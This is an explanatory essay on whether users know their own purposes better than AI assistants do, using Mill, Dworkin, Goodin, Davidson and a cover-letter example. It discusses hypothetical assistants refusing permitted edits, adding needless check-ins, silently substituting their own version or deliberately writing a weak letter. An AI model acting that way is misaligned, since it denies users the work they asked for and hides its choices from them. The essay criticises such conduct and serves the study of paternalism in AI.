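# Do users know their own purposes better than AI assistants do?

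## What does it mean for users to know their own purposes better than an assistant?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that carries out requests people make in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People use assistants to draft letters, fix code and talk through decisions, and some assistants can also send emails, book flights or submit forms. A request is usually a sentence or two long and contains little information about the user's life. Occasionally a request looks like a mistake, and the assistant has to choose between doing what the user asked and doing something that seems likely to serve the user better.

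An old reason for leaving a decision with the user is that she knows her own affairs best. John Stuart Mill gave that reason in *On Liberty* (1859), with governments and neighbours in mind, and AI assistants now use it as a stock phrase. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower the people who use them, classifies AI replies and gives "you know your situation best" as an example of one that preserves the user's autonomy. The phrase may be polite but false, and even if it is true, it may not settle what the assistant should do. This section covers choices that mainly affect the user herself, since a request that would hurt somebody else raises different questions.

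### Ends, means and what the user actually chose

Suppose a user applying for a job gives an assistant her draft cover letter and tells it to delete the paragraph about her doctorate, without saying why. A doctorate usually helps an application, so the instruction looks odd.

Her *end*, or purpose, is what she is trying to achieve or cares about. It includes how she weighs one aim against another, so wanting the job on any terms is a different end from wanting it only if the hours are decent. The *means* is the action or product she chooses to serve that end, in this case a letter without the paragraph. Her *circumstances* are the facts about her situation that affect which means will work, such as what the employer has told her or how long her savings will last.

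The same instruction can fall into different categories in this scheme. She may want the paragraph deleted because she thinks the letter will do better without it. The deletion is then a means, and facts about employers could show that it is a bad one. Or she may have left academic life with relief and no longer want to introduce herself by it. In that case, leaving out the doctorate is part of her purpose, and no fact about employers shows that she is wrong. The assistant can't tell from the instruction which of these is the case.

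An *explicit choice* is an option the user has stated plainly, such as deleting the paragraph. She has not said whether the "Dr" in her signature should go too, or how to join up the text on either side of the gap. Guessing what she wants in such details is *interpretation*, and no assistant can avoid it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects models that carry out tasks for a user to fill in missing details while keeping real-world side effects under control. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the company's account of how it wants Claude to behave, gives examples of bad guesses. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so offering only one takes the request too literally. A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content, so rewriting the content takes the request too liberally.

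To *override* is to do something other than what the user explicitly chose, openly or silently. Dropping the "Dr" from the signature is interpretation, even if the guess is wrong, but keeping the paragraph is an override because she stated her choice. Almost any override can pass for a generous interpretation: an assistant could argue that she wants the job and the paragraph will help her get it, so she "really" wants to keep it. Under this definition, keeping it is still an override, even if it would get her the job. Anthropic similarly tells Claude not to make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants.

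Slips of the pen are one hard case here. A user who leaves out a "not" has plainly stated something she did not choose. When a user may have made a mistake in her message, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's counterpart to the constitution, directs the assistant to lean towards asking before it does anything that could have serious consequences.

### When an override is paternalism

*Paternalism* is overruling a person's choice for that person's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or promote her interests, values or good. Lying counts as interference, and so does withholding information the person has a right to. This matters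 for assistants, which can seldom force a user to do anything but can mislead her in many ways. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophy paper, uses a wider first condition, interference with someone's decision-making, which fits assistants even better.

Overriding and paternalism can occur together, but either can occur without the other. An assistant that refuses a request because its developer fears a lawsuit has overridden the user, but not for her good, so the refusal fails the third condition for paternalism. An assistant might also delete the paragraph as she asked but withhold a discouraging fact to spare her feelings. This does not override her explicit choice, but it is plausibly paternalistic.

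Dworkin also separates *weak* paternalism, which interferes only with means that are likely to defeat the person's own ends, from *strong* paternalism, which interferes with ends it takes to be mistaken, confused or irrational. His example is the seatbelt. Making someone wear one is weak paternalism if she really does prefer safety to convenience. The strong paternalist would also put a helmet on the motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in his hair. (*Soft* paternalism is another idea, despite the name: interfering only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, or to find out whether it is.)

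### Five things an assistant can do with a request it doubts

Discussions of this problem tend to offer two options, obeying and refusing. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models answer vulnerable users, criticizes current approaches to alignment for treating safety and autonomy as a binary and leaving the responses in between largely unspecified. The criticism is fair about much of the argument over paternalism in AI, but too harsh on the two company documents above, which describe several responses in between. There are at least five options, and considering only two makes overriding the user look far more necessary than it is.

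| Response | What happens to the cover letter | Override? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | The assistant deletes the paragraph and returns the letter. | No |
| Comply and flag the doubt | It deletes the paragraph and adds that a doctorate usually helps an application. | No |
| Ask first | It asks whether she is sure, and changes nothing until she answers. | No |
| Decline openly | It leaves the paragraph in and tells her so. | Yes, an open one |
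| Silently do something else | It works the doctorate into another sentence and returns the letter as if it had done what she asked. | Yes, a silent one |

Anthropic says that when a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix her way. OpenAI likewise allows an assistant to push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects her final decision.

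Asking takes the user's time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what happens if the assistant guesses wrong. If the assistant is only editing a draft, the user can put a deleted paragraph back in a few seconds, so it may as well do what she asked and mention its concern. If it is about to submit an application that she cannot withdraw, a question is worth the small delay. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and gives the example of a user who wants old promotional emails deleted. The assistant offers to archive them instead, so that she can get them back, and waits for her answer. Anthropic counts needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. An assistant that kept asking "are you sure?" until the user gave up would also have declined the request without admitting it.

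Openly declining a request is an override under the definition above, though sometimes a very slight one, since this user can delete a paragraph herself. The refusal may not even meet Dworkin's first condition. He discusses a father who doubts one child's sense with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend for the child's benefit. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father interfered with anybody's liberty. Whether an assistant's refusal is similar depends on what claim the user has to its help and whether she can manage without it. A user who cannot see the screen and does all her correspondence through the assistant loses much more when it refuses.

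The silent override is the serious one, because she cannot correct what she does not know about. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how earlier exchanges with an assistant shape later ones, points out that having the final say over whether to use something an AI made does not by itself establish control over the action the AI carries out. She would probably notice the override when reading a one-page letter before sending it, but she might miss it in a forty-page grant application. Both companies rule out silent overrides. Anthropic wants Claude to be open about any part of a task it is not doing, as a "transparent conscientious objector", and never to hand over deliberately worse work while implying that it is the best it can do. OpenAI bars its models by default from pursuing goals covertly and from stepping outside the scope agreed with the user, with no exception for a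 step that seems to be in her best interest.

These statements describe what the companies intend, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its document. The passages cited here come from the document's October 2025 edition. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised it in August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

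### The cover letter in three versions

Whether the user knows better depends on facts that the example leaves out. The three cases below fill in those facts differently, but the user types the same instruction in each. Saying that an assistant "knows" something means only that it has the information and can act on it.

**Version A.** The assistant has only the request and the draft. The hiring manager has told the user that he turns away candidates with doctorates, so her instruction is right. The assistant is also right to believe that doctorates help most applications, but acting on that belief would ruin this one.

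In Version B, the assistant has read on the employer's website that the employer automatically rejects letters that omit the candidate's highest degree. The user has never seen this rule. She wants the job, but cutting the paragraph will get her letter rejected. Keeping it in against her instruction would be weak paternalism in Dworkin's sense, because it would serve a goal she already has.

**Version C.** The assistant has months of stored conversations with her, and they suggest that she does not want this job. Perhaps she has complained about the field for weeks and written happily about leaving it. The assistant now doubts whether she should be applying at all, and the paragraph has little to do with that doubt. The worry is that it might override her by deliberately writing a weak letter or refusing to finish it.

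Version C is plausible. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from their past interactions and uses those inferences to generate actions. The paper names paternalism as a risk and notes that AI systems often phrase their output in an authoritative way that hides the subjective judgments in it.

C also fits badly into the division between weak and strong paternalism. The assistant claims that she is wrong about herself, and that the record of what she has said is a better guide to her end than her instruction. It has not found her mistaken about the world, as in B, and it need not think that wanting such a job is irrational.

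An assistant cannot look up which version it is in. In B, it knows the website rule but not whether the user has private information. For all it knows, the same manager told her that he reads every letter himself and ignores the website. A real case can also combine A and B.

### The argument in three lines

The reason for siding with the user that runs through all this can be put as an argument:

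1. The user knows more than the assistant about her ends and her circumstances.
2. Whoever knows more should decide.
3. So the assistant should not override her explicit choice.

This is called the *epistemic argument* because it rests on who knows what. The philosopher Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, observes that paternalists suppose they can make wiser decisions than the people they act for, which the epistemic argument contradicts. Arneson (1998), in an encyclopedia article also titled *Paternalism*,, distinguishes the practical objection that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the objection that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whatever its results. The epistemic argument supports the practical objection by explaining why overriding people tends to go badly. Someone who believes in the right of autonomy doesn't need the epistemic argument, and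 could grant that the assistant knows better in B and in C but object to the override just as firmly.

The argument compares two judges without calling either infallible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the two disagree, the user picks the better option seven times in ten and the assistant three times in ten. She is often wrong, but deferring to her is still the better policy. So a list of her past mistakes does not refute line 1 unless the assistant would have made fewer. Likewise, OpenAI's remark that its assistant "rarely has complete knowledge of the user's intent, values, or context" is true and supports the user's side, but it does not settle the question, because her own knowledge is incomplete too.

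Each premise can be challenged without challenging the other. Line 1 is a factual claim that seems safe in A, but C challenges it directly. B is consistent with line 1 but shows a gap between the two premises. The user in B may well know more about what she wants and about her own situation, yet she lacks the one fact that decides whether her letter gets read. Under line 1, she knows more about her ends and circumstances, but under line 2, the decision goes to whoever knows more overall. She qualifies only if her knowledge outweighs what the assistant knows about the means, and sometimes it will not.

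Line 2 is a claim about who should have authority, so knowing more about a person's life would not prove or disprove it. A doctor usually knows more than a patient about what an operation will do, and most people still think the patient decides. A user who rests her whole case on Line 2 has also agreed in advance to defer to any assistant that really does know more.

The conclusion rules out only the last two responses in the table and leaves the other three open. In version B, the assistant can fully obey line 3 and still tell her about the rule on the website.

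## What did Mill argue, and where did he say the argument stops?

The claim that a person knows her own ends and circumstances best comes from one long passage in chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, where Mill explains why nobody may tell an adult not to do as he chooses with his own life for his own benefit. Mill gives several premises in a few lines, and one can be false even if the others are true.

### The passage in chapter 4

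One of Mill's premises is that a person has far more at stake in his own well-being than anyone else has. Mill calls other people's stake in it trifling, unless they are strongly attached to him, and society's stake "fractional, and altogether indirect". Having more at stake gives a person a reason to pay attention that an official lacks, though it doesn't make him wise.

Mill's premise about knowledge is narrower than people usually remember. He says that even a very ordinary person has far better means than anyone else of knowing "his own feelings and circumstances", but a person may fail to use those means. The premise also leaves out how the rest of the world works. A man knows that his knee hurts and that he has a flight on Friday, but Mill does not claim that he knows what is wrong with the knee. In the cover-letter case, the premise covers the user's relief at leaving academic life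 and her conversation with the hiring manager, but not how employers in general treat doctorates.

Outsiders have to rely on what Mill calls general presumptions, which are beliefs about what people usually want or need. These presumptions may be false. Even when they are true of most people, Mill thinks that those who see a case only from outside will misapply them about half the time. Version A of the cover letter goes wrong in this second way, because the user's application is an exception to what is usually true.

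These points do not yet show that outsiders should never step in, since the person will sometimes be wrong when the outsider is right. Mill therefore adds that the errors a person makes despite advice and warning matter far less than "the evil of allowing others to constrain him to what they deem his good". He is comparing two general practices, so a single case in which the outsider knew better does not refute him.

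Later in the chapter, Mill supports the comparison with what he calls the strongest argument of all, which is that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place. His historical examples include American laws against alcohol, Puritan bans on music and theatre, and Spain's ban on public worship outside the Catholic Church. He thinks majorities mostly consult their own tastes and call the result morality. He also considers the reply that society could forbid only the things that have ruined everyone who ever tried them. Mill agrees that a public that keeps to this limit is easy to imagine, but he doubts that one has ever existed.

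### Advice, however unwelcome

Mill rules out constraint, but he lets others offer a person arguments and exhortations, or even force these on his attention, as long as he remains the final judge. He thinks that people owe each other this help, and he wishes that politeness got in its way less often. As an exception, he allows a bystander to seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, but only when there is no time to warn him.

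So Mill has no objection to an assistant telling the user bluntly, without being asked, that cutting the doctorate is a mistake. Advice is also the proper use for general knowledge. Near the end of the book, he says the state should act as a "central depository" for the experience gained from many people's trials, and pass it on so that each can learn from the others. A language model trained on an enormous amount of other people's writing could do this job well. The user then gets the general presumption as information, which she can check against what she knows about herself.

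In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill draws a similar distinction between two kinds of government interference. In the first, which he calls authoritative, the government commands or forbids something and penalizes people who disobey. In the second, it gives advice or sets up a public service alongside private ones, such as a post office that leaves people free to send letters some other way. The second kind needs much less justification because nobody loses an option. An assistant can likewise keep the user's options open by returning the letter as requested, along with a second version that keeps the paragraph.

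### Who judges the work and who judges the product

The *Principles* also gives Mill's fullest account of where the argument stops. Book V, chapter 11, plainly states the *best-judge claim*, the empirical claim that a person usually judges his own interests more accurately than others do. Mill writes that most people take a sounder view of their interest, and of how to promote it, than a law can prescribe or an official can point out in the particular case. The comparison with an official is relevant to assistants because they also deal with one case at a time.

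Mill puts great weight on interest in the result. A government may have better access to information and be able to hire the best talent, but he thinks these advantages do not make up for caring less about the result. An assistant's wide reading alone would not impress him.

Mill then considers how far the claim extends. People who do a job usually judge the means better than the government does, because they gain or lose directly by the outcome and keep improving their methods. He asks whether the buyer is an equally good judge of the end. By "end" he means the thing produced and whether it is worth having, which differs from a person's purpose. A loaf is the baker's end in this sense, though the customer buys it as a means to breakfast. Mill trusts the buyer on ordinary goods, with some exceptions. When goods satisfy tastes or physical wants, there is "no appeal from the person who feels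 them", and people can also be presumed to know the tools of their own trade.

Mill's rule leaves the choice of means to workers mainly because they have a stake in the result. An assistant writing a letter for a user is in the worker's position and has the worker's skill, but the user is the one who loses the job if the letter fails. The assistant's skill is a fair reason to let it decide how to join the sentences on either side of a gap in the letter, but a poor reason to let it decide whether the gap should be there.

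### Exceptions where the person lacks the knowledge

Mill first doubts the buyer's judgment about education and anything else that improves character. People feel the lack of these least when they need them most, and those who do want them may be mistaken about what they want. He writes, "The uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation." Here the premise about knowledge fails for people's own feelings, where it had seemed most secure.

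Similarly, a user who is learning to write may ask an assistant to rewrite every paragraph without knowing what she would gain by doing it herself. Mill's remedy for adults is mild. He would oblige parents to have their children taught the basics, but the state may only offer its own schools and must not compel or bribe anyone to attend them. On that model, the assistant may offer a lesson, but it may not withhold the rewrite or secretly make it worse so that she learns more.

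Mill says the foundation of the rule breaks down entirely when people are incapable of judging their own interests. Young children and people with severe mental illness have as much at stake as anyone, but they cannot judge how to protect it. This exception applies to assistants too, since some users are children and some are in no state to decide. Mill does not put women in this class, and he calls it indefensible that the Factory Acts of his day restricted their working hours together with children's. He argues that women are as capable as men of managing their own concerns, and that only an unjust social position prevents them from doing so. An assistant that treated a user as incapable because of her age or her spelling would be relying on a general presumption again.

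Mill also withdraws the presumption when someone tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for him in the distant future. His examples are contracts to go on doing something for life, above all marriage. A person's judgment deserves trust when it rests on actual experience, especially present experience, and here he has none yet. *On Liberty* gives the extreme case of a man selling himself into slavery. A voluntary choice is ordinarily evidence that the person finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable, but the slave's staying isn't evidence of this because he can't leave.

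Suppose a user tells an assistant to block her brother's messages for ten years and to ignore any later request from her to unblock him. Mill's objection applies to the second instruction. He wants the law to require deliberation before such a commitment, and to release people from it when they make a good case. If she asks for her brother's messages in the third year, an assistant that refuses is holding her to a judgment she made before she knew what the silence would be like. The exception therefore favours her explicit choice now over her earlier one, so it doesn't support overriding her present choice.

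Mill's exception concerns commitments that bind a person over a long period, so a single irreversible act, such as submitting a job application, fits it less well. But in both cases the person learns from experience too late to correct the mistake, which is one more reason for the assistant to ask first.

### Exceptions where someone else is choosing

Using an AI assistant is delegation, which seems as if it could undermine Mill's whole argument. His example is the joint-stock company, whose many shareholders cannot run it themselves. Its directors own shares too, but they may gain more from managing badly than from managing well. The shareholders could remove the directors but hardly ever do. Mill concludes that this is scarcely management by the people whose interests are at stake, and that the state might do the work as well or better.

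The premises fail for the directors, but Mill does not say that the shareholders have become bad judges of what they want from the company. So whether the argument applies to an assistant's user depends on what she has delegated. If she says "find me a job and apply for it", the assistant does the choosing, and nobody can defend its choices by saying that she knows her own affairs best. If she says "delete the paragraph", she has delegated only the typing, and the case for deferring to her choice is as strong as it was before.

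A user who approves forty applications without reading them has formally chosen, but she is like a shareholder who could dismiss the directors and never does. The assistant should hesitate to treat her approval as strong evidence of what she wants, but her inattention doesn't give it any authority. Mill argues in *On Liberty* that the freedom to run one's own life gives nobody a licence to treat another person's affairs as his own. He had husbands and fathers in mind, but the rule also fits an assistant that keeps a user's doctorate in an application because it has its own idea of a good application.

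The best-judge claim also doesn't cover acts done for the benefit of other people, by which Mill chiefly meant charity. A user who asks an assistant to plan her father's move into a care home has privileged information about her own feelings but much less about his. The exception clearly has a counterpart in the use of assistants, but such choices don't mainly affect the user.

One of Mill's exceptions applies even when all the premises of his argument hold. He supposes that factory workers would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten, for nearly the same pay. A worker who goes home early on his own loses his job or a tenth of his wages, so the workers may need a law that binds them all. The law would carry out their own judgment of their interest, which none of them can act on alone. Assistants could create a similar problem if every applicant used one to write a longer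 letter when all of them would have preferred a one-page limit. But an assistant that shortened one user's letter against her instructions would only put her at a disadvantage, like the worker who goes home early.

### How much of Mill's case rests on knowledge?

Scholars disagree about how much of Mill's opposition to paternalism depends on the epistemic argument. They are trying to explain his *liberty principle*, which says that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. Mill was also a utilitarian, who judged rules by the happiness they produce. One would expect a utilitarian to allow exceptions whenever interfering does more good than harm, but Mill allows none for the competent adult's own good.

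Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, treats Mill's principle as a rule about who decides. On this reading, Mill gives each decision to the most competent party available, and a rational adult is always more likely than anyone else to judge well on matters that concern only himself. He will sometimes be wrong, but it is always irrational to replace a better judge with a worse one. Turner finds the same reasoning where Mill leaves local business to local authorities, because central government lacks detailed knowledge, and where he tells civilized countries to stay out of each other's internal affairs, because outsiders have no chance of understanding them. Mill also argued from competence that educated people should have extra votes.

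If that is right, evidence can overturn the principle. Turner thinks Mill could accept, given modern psychology and behavioural economics, that people are not always the best judges, and so give up his absolute ban on paternalism. Mill's other main defence of liberty would survive, because it rests on how people and societies develop when individuals are free to live differently.

Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, replies that Mill already knew, without evidence from psychology, that people choose badly. In the same chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill describes adults whose folly compels others to regard them as fools, and insists that nobody may stop them. Riley infers that Mill knew other people would sometimes, perhaps often, judge better than the individual, and still gave the individual the right to choose, even badly. He reconciles this right with Mill's utilitarianism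 by arguing that Mill ranks the pleasure attached to justice, and to the security of having rights, infinitely above any ordinary benefit from interference.

Riley still gives the epistemic argument a role, though he calls it provisional. A competent person is the best judge of her own good *as she conceives it*, provided she has the relevant public information, which others may need to supply through advice or warnings. In version B of the cover letter, the user doesn't meet that condition until someone tells her about the rule on the employer's website, and telling her is enough to meet it.

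The *Principles* gives Turner good support, because there Mill repeatedly withdraws the presumption when the person stops being the better judge. But Riley is right that "always" is a very strong word for a claim about competence, and the passage on fools fits poorly with it. A firm rule can be defended on grounds of knowledge without claiming that people always know better than outsiders. Outsiders may sometimes know better but be unable to tell when, and then a policy of stepping in will do badly overall. This defense fits Mill's remark about the odds, although it makes the rule only as strong as the odds are.

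Other readers base the principle on individuality, Mill's ideal of people developing by living in their own way. This ideal gives a reason for restraint even when someone else knows better. Turner answers that, within a utilitarian theory, it supports only a presumption against coercion, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. Readers also disagree about how strict the principle is. *Mill versus Paternalism* holds that Mill meant an absolute ban, and that what is now called soft paternalism severely qualifies it.

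At the other extreme, *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), a paper in experimental economics, interprets Mill as saying that people should be left free unless they know too little about the consequences of their actions. The experimenters varied how much a "Chooser" knew about two options, to see whether other people intervened more when she knew less. They studied a situation in which nobody could give the Chooser the missing knowledge. This isolates the effect of ignorance, but it rules out what Mill would have tried first, which is to inform her. An assistant in conversation with a user can nearly always do that.

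### From coercion to an assistant's override

Mill was writing about laws backed by penalties and public opinion harsh enough to work like law. Assistants seldom have that kind of power. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, cites Mill in discussing when a system may "constrain, redirect or resist" a user's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term good. These are very different acts, and Mill's argument counts more strongly against some than others.

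Mill's argument is hardest to apply when an assistant openly refuses a request. *On Liberty* lets people avoid someone whose conduct they dislike and prefer others to him in "optional good offices", meaning favours that they don't owe him. Declining to edit a letter looks like withholding a favour. But Mill allows avoidance as a use of the avoider's own freedom, and an assistant that declines to edit a letter to make the user keep her paragraph is trying to steer her. She may also be paying for the service, which makes the help less like a favour.

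Mill says a public post office leaves people free because they can use another carrier, and he complains that gas and water companies without real competitors are harder to hold to account than the government. Likewise, an assistant's refusal comes much closer to constraint if every other assistant the user could turn to has the same policy.

Silent substitution is easier to condemn than open refusal, even though it involves no force. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican idea of freedom as independence from another's arbitrary power, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit considers interference unjust only if someone tries, more or less deliberately, to worsen the position from which another person chooses. An open refusal leaves the user roughly where she was before she asked. If the assistant secretly works the doctorate back in, she is worse off, because she believes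 the job is done and has stopped looking for another way.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a philosophical account of how AI systems can help or wrong people, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning the state. Its definition of unjustified paternalism includes replacing someone's options with the ones you think are best for her when you could have given her the information to choose for herself. The silent override in version B fits this definition exactly, since the assistant could have told the user about the website.

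Mill's premises about governments don't all apply equally well to AI assistants. His premise about interest still holds in that the user lives with the result and the assistant doesn't, but it explains less well why outsiders judge badly. Mill's officials were careless because other people's affairs bored them, whereas a developer can make a program read a stranger's letter as closely as the developer likes. But the developer has its own interests, and what keeps customers or avoids complaints may differ from what serves this user.

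Mill's premise about knowledge holds most clearly when the assistant has only a short request to go on, and becomes less secure as the assistant learns more about the user. A model trained on other people's writing also brings many general presumptions to every conversation. But unlike a legislature, which cannot ask each citizen whether a law suits him, an assistant can ask the user whether an action suits them before taking it. It can therefore avoid misapplying those presumptions more easily, and has less excuse for overriding the user without asking.

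Mill's claim that the evil of constraining people outweighs the errors they would make if left alone needs the most revision when applied to AI assistants. Much of that evil came from punishment, from the resentment that coercion breeds, and from majorities that would not stop at the worst cases. An assistant that refuses to edit one letter does little of this harm, so his absolute ban applies less strongly to refusals. His historical evidence about meddling majorities also does not show how often an assistant would interfere wrongly. A developer could restrict overrides to a short list of well-tested cases, a limit that Mill said no public had ever kept to, and then measure how often those overrides were wrong. For choices that mainly affect the user, the developer would usually have to ask users whether the override was wrong.

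## Do people have special access to their own ends, or only better information?

Mill says that a person has far better means than anyone else of knowing his own feelings and circumstances, but he doesn't explain what those means are. One possibility is *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has. Another is that people have more information about themselves, because only they have been present for their whole lives. If a user is only better informed, an assistant with enough information could know her purposes as well as she does, but no amount of information would give it privileged access to her mind.

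### Goodin's four versions of the claim

In *Liberalism and the best-judge principle* (1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes four things people might mean when they call someone the best judge of her own interests. He argues that only the weakest is defensible, and that it doesn't always support leaving people alone.

The strongest version holds that a person is the *only* judge of her own interests. Her interests are whatever she says they are, and there is no right answer until she gives one. Anyone else who seems to be judging them is predicting what she will say, as court-watchers predict a ruling. Defenders of this view appeal to privileged access. They argue that nobody else can judge her interests because nobody else can have her feelings.

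Goodin replies that if other people had to get inside a person's head to know her interests, it would be useless for her to tell them, because a report doesn't take anyone inside her head either. Yet people understand each other's statements about their interests and act on them all the time. Such statements also give reasons. If an employee says only "I want the desk by the window", her manager can grant the demand without understanding it. If she says that the desk would be good for her because strip lighting gives her migraines, he has to see why the desk matters before he can accept her reason, and so he judges her interest along with her. A manager who already knew about the migraines could have reached the same judgment before she spoke.

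The argument shows that the manager can judge the employee's interests, but the employee may still usually judge them better. It also concerns interests, which depend on facts about means and circumstances as well as on ends. Goodin expects that philosophers will have to rework the idea of privileged access, but he deliberately leaves that debate aside. His objection is compatible with the employee having a special way of knowing what she cares about, even though her manager can work out what would be good for her.

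In another version of the claim, other people may judge her interests well, perhaps better than she does, but her own judgment should count because she alone will suffer if it is wrong. Goodin accepts this where a benefit depends on the person's own view of it. He cites John Locke's argument that forcing people to worship cannot save them, because only sincere belief would, and he adds that a lawyer's recommendation is a poor basis for a friendship. In other cases, he thinks the claim is often false. For example, a driver who misjudges the gap when overtaking a tractor also hurts the person in the oncoming car. Goodin says that if the claim covers only choices that hurt nobody but the chooser, it will be too narrow to guide much social policy. A bad cover letter mostly hurts the person who sends it, so this objection has less force there.

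A related argument is that a person should judge for herself because she will have only herself to blame. Goodin answers that many people dislike responsibility so much that they will accept a worse outcome to avoid being answerable for a bad one. Making them responsible can therefore distort the judgment it was meant to protect. It would also *make* people judge for themselves, when respecting their autonomy only requires letting them. For example, a user who tells an assistant to pick the font hasn't given up her autonomy. Responsibility may still be a moral reason not to override people, but that reason wouldn't depend on who knows more.

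That leaves the best-judge claim, which is only about what is usually true. Goodin thinks it fails in recognizable kinds of cases. People who can't bring themselves to pursue a goal may decide that they never wanted it. People also act as if bad odds applied only to others, and they care too little about the distant future.

### Would an assistant escape the distortions?

Goodin recognizes that one person's bad judgment doesn't make anyone else's better, but he argues that public officials do have an advantage in these cases because the outcome doesn't affect them personally. An official isn't embarrassed when a smoker fails to quit. He plans from statistics in which some smokers certainly fall ill, and he works for an institution that will outlast all of them. Mill drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He thought officials judged badly because they had so little at stake.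 Both could be right, because a large stake makes people pay attention but also gives them a motive for wishful thinking.

An assistant shares some of the official's immunity. It doesn't lose face when a user abandons a plan, and it can apply the failure rate of new restaurants to her restaurant without discounting it out of hope, as she would. But much of its information about her comes from her. If she has insisted for weeks that she never cared about the promotion she didn't get, its records contain that face-saving version. Training an assistant to give pleasing answers would make this worse.

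The comparison with officials fails more seriously when the assistant has to decide about one person. An official who taxes tobacco needs to know that smoking will kill some of the people who pay the tax, but he needn't know which ones. An assistant that refuses to help a user plan her restaurant has to be right about her. Suppose six in ten such restaurants close within three years (an invented figure). That might justify a public warning, but the assistant still can't tell whether hers will stay open. It also can't tell from the failure rate whether she would rather try and fail than never try.

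Goodin relies on elections to keep officials from neglecting voters' long-term interests, since voters can remove those who do. A user can change assistants, but her leaving puts little pressure on the developer, and she won't leave because of an override she never noticed. So his argument gives an assistant good reason to tell users about odds and distant consequences, which it may well judge better than they do, but much weaker support for overriding them.

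### Looking inward

Restaurant odds are facts about means, but whether anyone could know a user's *ends* as well as she does depends on how people know their own minds, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes privileged access as having two parts: self-knowledge is unusually secure, and people get at least some of it by a method they can use only on themselves.

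Very few philosophers now think that people are always right about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, whose therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. He is mistaken, but Kate trusts his insight and believes him, so she becomes mistaken too. An assistant that confidently tells users what their motives are could mislead them in the same way.

The traditional account is that people know their own minds by a kind of inner observation. This is most convincing for sensations. Many philosophers hold that there is no difference between how a pain seems and how it is, so a person who attends to it carefully is unlikely to be wrong about it. Others compare introspection to a scanner that detects the mind's own states much as eyes detect a table. One of them, David Armstrong, thought such a scanner could in principle be connected to someone else's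 mind. If so, people have exclusive access to their own minds only because of how they are built.

Looking inward isn't enough to identify one's ends, because a desire is more than a feeling. To want lemonade is partly to be disposed to go to the fridge if you think there is some in it, and to be pleased at the prospect of drinking it. Someone who notices a pang of longing can't tell from the pang alone whether the rest of this pattern is there. When the desire is for a career, the pattern may take months to appear. Inner observation still gives the user evidence that the assistant lacks, such as dread she felt when reading a job advert but didn't mention in the chat. She then has to interpret the dread, which might only mean that she hates interviews.

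### Davidson: the speaker and the interpreter

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that looking for a special inner faculty was a mistake. His essays in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) begin from the way people treat one another's statements. When someone sincerely says that she believes, wants or intends something, her hearers presume that she is right, and they make no such presumption when she talks about somebody else's mind. Davidson calls this *first person authority*. Other people's evidence can sometimes prove her wrong, but she usually has no evidence for what she says about herself and doesn't need any. She also keeps her special claim to be right about her own attitudes after somebody has corrected her, unlike an eyewitness, whom people stop believing after enough mistakes.

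Davidson explains the presumption by the difference between speaking and interpreting. Suppose a speaker says "Wagner died happy", and both he and his hearer know that he holds the sentence true and knows what he means by it. He then knows what he believes, but the hearer may not, because she has to work out what he means and could get it wrong. The speaker cannot wonder in the same way whether he generally means what he says. To show why, Davidson imagines a hearer who shares no language with the speaker and has only his sounds and actions to go on. If the speaker did not use his sounds consistently, there would be nothing to interpret, so anyone who can interpret him at all has to presume that he usually knows what he means.

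An assistant, like any hearer, always has to interpret what a user says. If a user says that she wants a "safe" job, the assistant has to guess whether she means one that is hard to lose or one where nobody gets hurt, but she doesn't have to guess. With a long record of her conversations, the assistant would guess better, but it would still be interpreting her.

The explanation works better for beliefs than for ends. It shows how a woman who says "I want this job" knows that she believes she wants it, but not why that belief is likely to be true. Davidson extends the presumption to desires and intentions but concentrates on belief, and he says a person's authority is less direct when a claim involves causes. The user in the cover-letter case therefore has firmer authority when she says she wants the job than when she explains why she wants the doctorate left out.

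The presumption also covers only what she currently says about herself. If she wrote in March that she wanted to leave the field, the assistant had good reason to believe her then. By June that message is ordinary evidence, and the presumption applies to what she says in June.

### Moran: settling a question by deciding it

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Richard Moran (2004) explains the authority differently, by distinguishing *theoretical* questions about one's own mind from *deliberative* ones. Someone who stops in a kitchen doorway and wonders "What was I about to do?" is asking a theoretical question, because she already had an intention and needs to rediscover it. "What am I going to do now?" is deliberative, because she answers it by making up her mind, and until she does there may be no intention to discover.

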